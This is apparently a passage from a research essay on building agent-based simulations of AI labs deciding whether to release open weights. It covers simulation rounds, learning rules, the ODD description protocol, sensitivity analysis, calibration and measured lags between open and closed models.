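No published agent-based simulation seems to let AI labs change how open they are from one round to the next. The closest models are games that researchers solved mathematically. In Habibi's game, a single firm decides each period whether to open its model permanently or wait, and no rival responds. Xu and colleagues' game lasts only two periods. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, but neither can publish anything. Landolt and colleagues have a single lab choose one release date. Among simulations with many agents, *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) covers AI systems that compete for users, but not what their developers release. In the prototype where language models play four AI companies, the companies have no option to release a model.

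### One round of the simulation

A modeller could build a complete simulation from these parts by giving each round five steps:

1. *Develop*: each lab adds its own work, and some luck, to its capability. It also decides how fast to go. Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium suggests a simple rule for this. A lab that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.
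2. *Release*: each lab decides separately for each finished model whether to keep it private, sell access, give defenders a head start or publish the weights. Published weights stay public.
3. *Absorb*: rivals and other developers learn from new releases, as far as their time and hardware allow. They also learn something from closed models, for example by training on their outputs.
4. *Use and misuse*: customers, defenders and attackers take up what they can get, and the program records the benefits and the harm. A pause need not stop the harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, capabilities that are already ahead of safety knowledge stay dangerous while the labs wait.
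5. *Revise*: some labs change their release policy in response to what they have seen.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that labs in Mladenovic and colleagues' race choose their openness during development, whereas Commey's own model begins once the AI model is finished. Putting the release decision after development lets a simulated lab see what it has built before it decides.

The program has to store the following state variables between rounds:

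| Entity | State variables |
|---|---|
| **Lab** | Actual capability, announced capability, beliefs about each rival, money, level of care, release policy |
| **Model** | Owner, capability, release date, who has access, which model it came from |
| **Other developer** | Base model in use, spare time and hardware |
| **Attacker or defender** | Whether it has the released model or a substitute, and what it has attacked or protected |
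| **World** | Safety knowledge, total benefit, total harm |

In outline, the program is short:

```
create labs, models, developers, attackers and defenders
repeat for each round:
    for each lab:
        choose speed and care
        capability = capability + own work + luck
    for each lab, using only what it can see:
        choose a release policy for each unreleased model
    carry out all releases together
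    for each lab and developer:
        absorb new releases, up to capacity
    for each customer, attacker and defender:
        use any model or substitute it can get
    record progress, lead, lag, adoption, benefit and harm
    for each lab, with some probability:
        revise the release policy
```

Whether labs decide at the same time or in turn can determine the result. In the earlier case of two labs with equally dangerous models, each does best by matching the other. Suppose A released its last model and B withheld its own. If both choose their best reply to the other's last choice at the same time, A switches to withholding and B to releasing, and they keep swapping with each new generation of models. If they decide in turn, the first to decide matches the other, which then has no reason to change, so both withhold from then on if A goes first and both release if B does.

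*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) simulates people choosing whether to use AI. In each time step of length δt, every agent revises its choice with probability 1 − e^(−λδt), using the payoffs from the start of the step. This formula lets the modeller change the length of a time step without changing λ, the average rate at which agents reconsider. For example, a lab that reconsiders its policy once a year on average revises it in 22 per cent of quarterly time steps.

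### Three labs over several rounds

The three-lab race, with the same invented numbers as before, shows how much depends on the last step. In equilibrium only C, the weakest lab, was open, and A stood at 10.5, B at 9 and C at 7. Subtracting the best rival's figure from each lab's own gives payoffs of 1.5 for A, −1.5 for B and −3.5 for C.

If labs choose their best reply, C stays open, because closing would lower its payoff to −5. If C instead compares itself with A under the Fermi rule, with an intensity of selection of 1, it copies A's closed policy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−5)), or 0.993, because A's payoff is 5 higher. Once it does, all three labs are closed. C is worse off, but it never reopens because it has no open lab left to copy. The positions, gains and spillovers are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the learning rule.

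C goes wrong because A's high payoff has little to do with its policy and comes from starting five points ahead. Under "probe and adjust", the rule from Heesen's work on scientists, C might try closing for one round, see its payoff drop and open again. The outcome changes again if labs compare how far each moved during the round. C advanced by 2 and A by 0.5, so A would copy C's openness with probability 0.82, even though opening would cut A's lead from 1.5 to 0.5.

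When labs copy payoffs, it also matters which lab is open at the start. Suppose that in each round one lab, picked at random, compares itself with another and may copy its policy, and that positions always start again from 10, 8 and 5. Sooner or later all three labs have the same policy. Solving the equations for every combination of policies gives the chance that they all end up open:

| Intensity of selection | Only C open at the start | Only A open at the start |
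|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 82% |

When selection strength is zero, payoffs have no influence and each lab is equally likely to be the one whose policy takes over. As selection gets stronger, the labs become more likely to copy the leading lab's policy, whatever it is.

In a longer simulation, positions would carry over from round to round, and the modeller would have to decide whether the gains from openness repeat. Suppose all three labs make equal progress through their own work, which can be left out because it doesn't change the gaps between them. If C gains 2 from openness every round while giving A 0.5 and B 1, then A, B and C stand at 11.5, 11 and 11 after three rounds and at 12, 12 and 13 after four, so the lab that started weakest takes the lead by sharing its work. If each round's gains and spillovers are instead half those of the round before,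 the labs approach 11, 10 and 9 and keep their order. The one-round game is consistent with both versions, so a modeller who wants to know which lab wins has to find out how quickly the benefits of openness shrink.

### Describing the model

A mathematical model is complete once its equations are on the page. A simulation consists of many small decisions in a program, and readers of early agent-based models often could not rebuild them from the published description. Ecologists proposed a standard format in 2006, the ODD protocol, whose name stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out its current version. It has seven elements, which a model of labs could fill in like this:

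| Element | Content for a model of labs |
|---|---|
| **1. Purpose and patterns** | The question, such as when openness spreads, and the real-world patterns by which to judge the model |
| **2. Entities, state variables and scales** | Labs, models and the rest, and the length of a round |
| **3. Process overview and scheduling** | The five steps, and whether labs decide together or in turn |
| **4. Design concepts** | Eleven topics, including how agents learn and what they can observe |
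| **5. Initialization** | Starting capabilities and policies |
| **6. Input data** | Outside events that the model takes as given, such as a change in the supply of chips |
| **7. Submodels** | The full rules and equations for each step |

The design concept that Grimm and colleagues consider the most important of the eleven requires the modeller to separate what the rules impose from what emerges from the agents' decisions. For example, if the program instructs weak labs to open, their openness is an assumption, so the modeller cannot report it as a finding.

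They also found that many authors describe the story they have in mind instead of the code, and offer a motto: "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." In the three-lab example, an author might write that "labs imitate successful rivals". A reader could not tell whether success means a high payoff or fast progress, even though one meaning closes the industry and the other tends to open it.

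Grimm and colleagues recommend explaining why each part of the model is there, where each parameter value came from, and how each submodel behaves when run alone. It also helps to state which way the model's simplifications err, as Landolt and colleagues do. Defenders in their model can see exactly how far attackers have got, which makes defence look easier than it is. The simulated harm is an upper bound because attackers care only about damage and ignore their own costs.

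A full description under the ODD protocol usually takes five to ten pages, and many authors move it to a supplement that few people read. Outside the life sciences, the share of agent-based papers that use ODD had not grown much by 2019.

### Repeated runs and sensitivity analysis

A single run of a simulation that involves chance shows only one possible outcome. If the true chance of an open industry is 25 per cent, as in one cell of the three-lab table, an estimate from 100 runs will typically be off by about four percentage points, and one from 10,000 runs by about 0.4. Rare outcomes need many more runs. If the true chance is 0.4 per cent, 100 runs will produce no open industry about two-thirds of the time, and a modeller might wrongly conclude that one was impossible.

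*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) repeats its simulations adequately. It simulates 512 users who copy one another's AI assistants under the Fermi rule for 2,000 generations. The researchers ran each setting 100 times and averaged the last 100 generations, when early chance events should matter less. Averages can still mislead, so the report should also include the spread of results across runs. Every run of the three-lab example ends with all labs open or all closed, so reporting only that a quarter of labs were open on average would describe an outcome that no run produces.

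Repeating a simulation accounts for chance but not for uncertainty about the parameters. To address that uncertainty, modellers use sensitivity analysis, varying the parameters and assumptions to see which conclusions still hold. The simplest method is to change one parameter at a time, but this can miss interactions. In the three-lab table, for example, stronger selection makes an open industry less likely when C is the open lab and more likely when A is. A modeller who varied the intensity of selection from only one of these starting points would miss that the direction of its effect depends on which lab is open.

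Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical. Ten parameters with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations, and 100 runs of each would mean nearly a billion runs. Modellers therefore sample combinations spread evenly over each parameter's range, as Commey did.

Changing a rule in a simulation can affect the results more than changing a number. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* repeats its simulation with a different rule for revising choices. Under that rule, a group of highly skilled people kept working without AI, because those who outperformed AI users switched only when they tried something at random. The equivalent for a model of labs would be to repeat every main result with best replies, copying, and trial and error, and to report any conclusion that holds under only one of these rules as specific to that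 rule.

The same researchers also tested whether a temporary change has a permanent effect. They raised one parameter for a while, returned it to its original value, and counted a run as locked in if more than half the population still used AI 400 time units later. A modeller could test a subsidy for openness the same way. In the three-lab example, suppose the subsidy lasts until all three labs are open. If labs copy one another, they stay open after it ends, because no closed lab is left to imitate. If they choose best replies, A and B close again and only C stays open.

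### Fitting the model and testing it

A model meant to guide policy also has to resemble the world. Calibration sets its parameters from measurements. Validation then compares its predictions with data not used for calibration. Zhang and Vorobeychik examined 43 agent-based models of how innovations spread, all using real data, and found that few were both properly calibrated and properly validated.

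The most common fault was testing a model on the data used to build it. Berger's influential simulation of Chilean farmers, for example, matched actual land use reasonably well, but Berger had used the same land-use data to set the parameters. Several later farming models were tested the same way. Karsai and others fitted a model of the spread of Skype to five years of data, then checked it against the last six months of those same five years. Other researchers tested only one part of their simulation. Sun and Müller carefully tested their model of an individual farmer's decision on held-out data, but never tested the full simulation, in which farmers influenced each other.

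Zhang and Vorobeychik's best example is a model of rooftop solar adoption in San Diego County, which they built with colleagues. They first used records of individual purchases from the early part of the period to estimate how each household decided whether to buy. They then simulated these decision rules and compared the forecasts with later purchases, both for single households and in total. They also calibrated a rival model in the more usual way, by adjusting its parameters until total adoption matched the early data. The comparison strongly suggested that this method had fitted the rival model to noise in the data. Another good example is Chica and Rand's model of a phone app's spread, which they tuned on the first 60 days and tested on the last 30.

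Adjusting parameters to match a total, which Zhang and Vorobeychik call macro-calibration, is risky because many settings can produce the same total. They suggest keeping a range of settings that fit, instead of a single best one, and matching several patterns at different levels. For AI labs, these patterns might include the time lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, developers' tendency to close models that have a large lead, and the concentration of fine-tuning, with about 1 per cent of base models accounting for 80 per cent of fine-tuned versions. A simulation can easily match one of these patterns by accident, but is much less likely to match all of them with one set of parameters, particularly if the modeller used only some of them for calibration.

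A modeller could estimate a release rule from labs' decisions up to the end of 2025 and then try to predict the releases of 2026. The modeller could also leave out each lab in turn, fit the rule to the others and predict the missing lab's decisions. Both tests would be weak with existing data, because only about a dozen developers have released leading models and one company's decisions are not independent of each other. But they would at least expose a rule that fits the decisions used to estimate it and fails to predict others.

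A forecast about the gap between open and closed models is an example of such a test. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open-weight model at the frontier would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The two used different indexes of capability, but a three-month gap is too large for that difference to explain.

### What can be measured

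The lag between open and closed models is one of the better-measured quantities. Raschka takes the score of an open-weight model and counts the days since a closed model scoring at least as high first became publicly available. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. On release day, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

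The lag therefore rises by a day every day and drops when a new open-weight model comes out. Any simulation with separate releases will produce this saw-tooth pattern, so matching it is no evidence for a particular release rule, and the size of the drops is a better test.

Other measures give somewhat different values. The research group Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months on the length of task that models can complete. At the rate closed models are improving, that length grows 1.74-fold over the same period. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model in October matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

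The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests, in which case the public figure understates the lag. A simulation needs a separate lag for each ability that matters to it. For misuse, the relevant figure is the cyber lag because, as AISI notes, it is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download models with similar abilities.

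All these figures use release dates. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a modeller should compare the figures with the simulated lag between releases, not between internal models.

Epoch AI publishes a table of model releases that gives each model's developer, release date, score and form of access. It shows, for instance, that OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and, two days later, the closed GPT-5, which scored nine points higher. The scores are uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, although errors that affect all models alike would partly cancel out.

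Modellers can base adoption on download counts and model family trees from Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the share of open models in one marketplace changes with their price and ability relative to closed models. Simulating customers requires this kind of relationship. Some direct evidence on attackers' costs comes from an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

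### What nobody can measure yet

Spillovers between labs are much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how a lab would have progressed without its rival's release. A steady lag says little about them. Suppose closed models advance by one month's worth of progress every month. An open-weight lab achieves a fraction *r* of that by its own work, and spillovers from the closed labs add *s* for each month by which it trails. The lag is steady when

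lag = (1 − *r*) / *s*

These invented combinations all give the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured:

| Own work *r* | Spillover *s* | Lag now | Lag a year after spillovers stop | Time to close half of a sudden extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 months | 6.4 months | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 months | 8.8 months | 7 months |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 months | 13.6 months | 3.5 months |

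Every row fits the present lag, so a modeller who calibrated only to that lag could choose any of them and predict that cutting off spillovers would add anywhere from two to ten months to it within a year. The last column could help distinguish the rows, because a strong spillover lets other labs catch up quickly after a closed lab suddenly leaps ahead. Such leaps are rare, however, and a lab that has fallen behind may also catch up by spending more on its own research.

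Disasters pose a different problem because the race models assume a risk of an accident that wipes out the labs' gains, and no such accident has happened. Suppose an industry has operated for 100 lab-years (ten labs for ten years, say) without one. If the annual risk were 3 per cent per lab, the chance of such a clean record would be about 5 per cent, so the record does not firmly exclude a risk that high. A risk of 0.01 per cent would also fit. Over the next 100 lab-years, the higher risk implies a 95 per cent chance of at least one disaster and the lower risk a 1 per cent chance. Data on near misses might narrow the range, but only if somebody knew how often near misses turn into disasters. Until then, a modeller can only assume different levels of risk and report the level at which each conclusion changes.

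### Whether a flexible model can be informative

A critic could say that a simulation with so many unmeasured parameters will yield whatever its author wants. Kathleen Carley, whom Zhang and Vorobeychik quote, warned that with large models there is "no guarantee that the model is doing anything more than curve fitting". The three-lab example seems to confirm the criticism, since changing the learning rule is enough to turn an open industry into a closed one.

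The model can still show which assumptions matter, and therefore what to find out next. If labs choose best replies, C's decision depends on how much its release helps A, and C closes if A gains more than 2. If labs copy payoffs, A's gain hardly matters, because C copies A's closed policy with probability 0.98 even when A gains nothing from C's release. An expensive study of spillovers would therefore be worthwhile only if labs choose best replies, so it makes sense to investigate how labs revise their policies before measuring what they learn from one another.

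This defence is limited because sensitivity analysis ranks only the assumptions that somebody thought to include, and an author can hide an inconvenient one by giving it a narrow range. Publishing the code and a full description lets other people widen the range or replace the assumption. The defence also covers only exploratory uses of the model. Someone who wants to forecast the effect of banning open weights needs a model that has successfully predicted new data, which most of Zhang and Vorobeychik's 43 models had not done.

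Release histories offer some evidence on how labs revise their release policies. Meta, known for its open Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 with access only through its own service. Meta may have copied the closed policy of more successful rivals. But the switch also fits Habibi's model, which predicts that a firm will close if its lead over the free alternatives is large enough. Muse Spark scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model released that month. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would need cases where they predict different choices. For example, a lab with no lead over the free alternatives but with prospering closed rivals would probably close if it copied those rivals, whereas Habibi's model predicts it would open.
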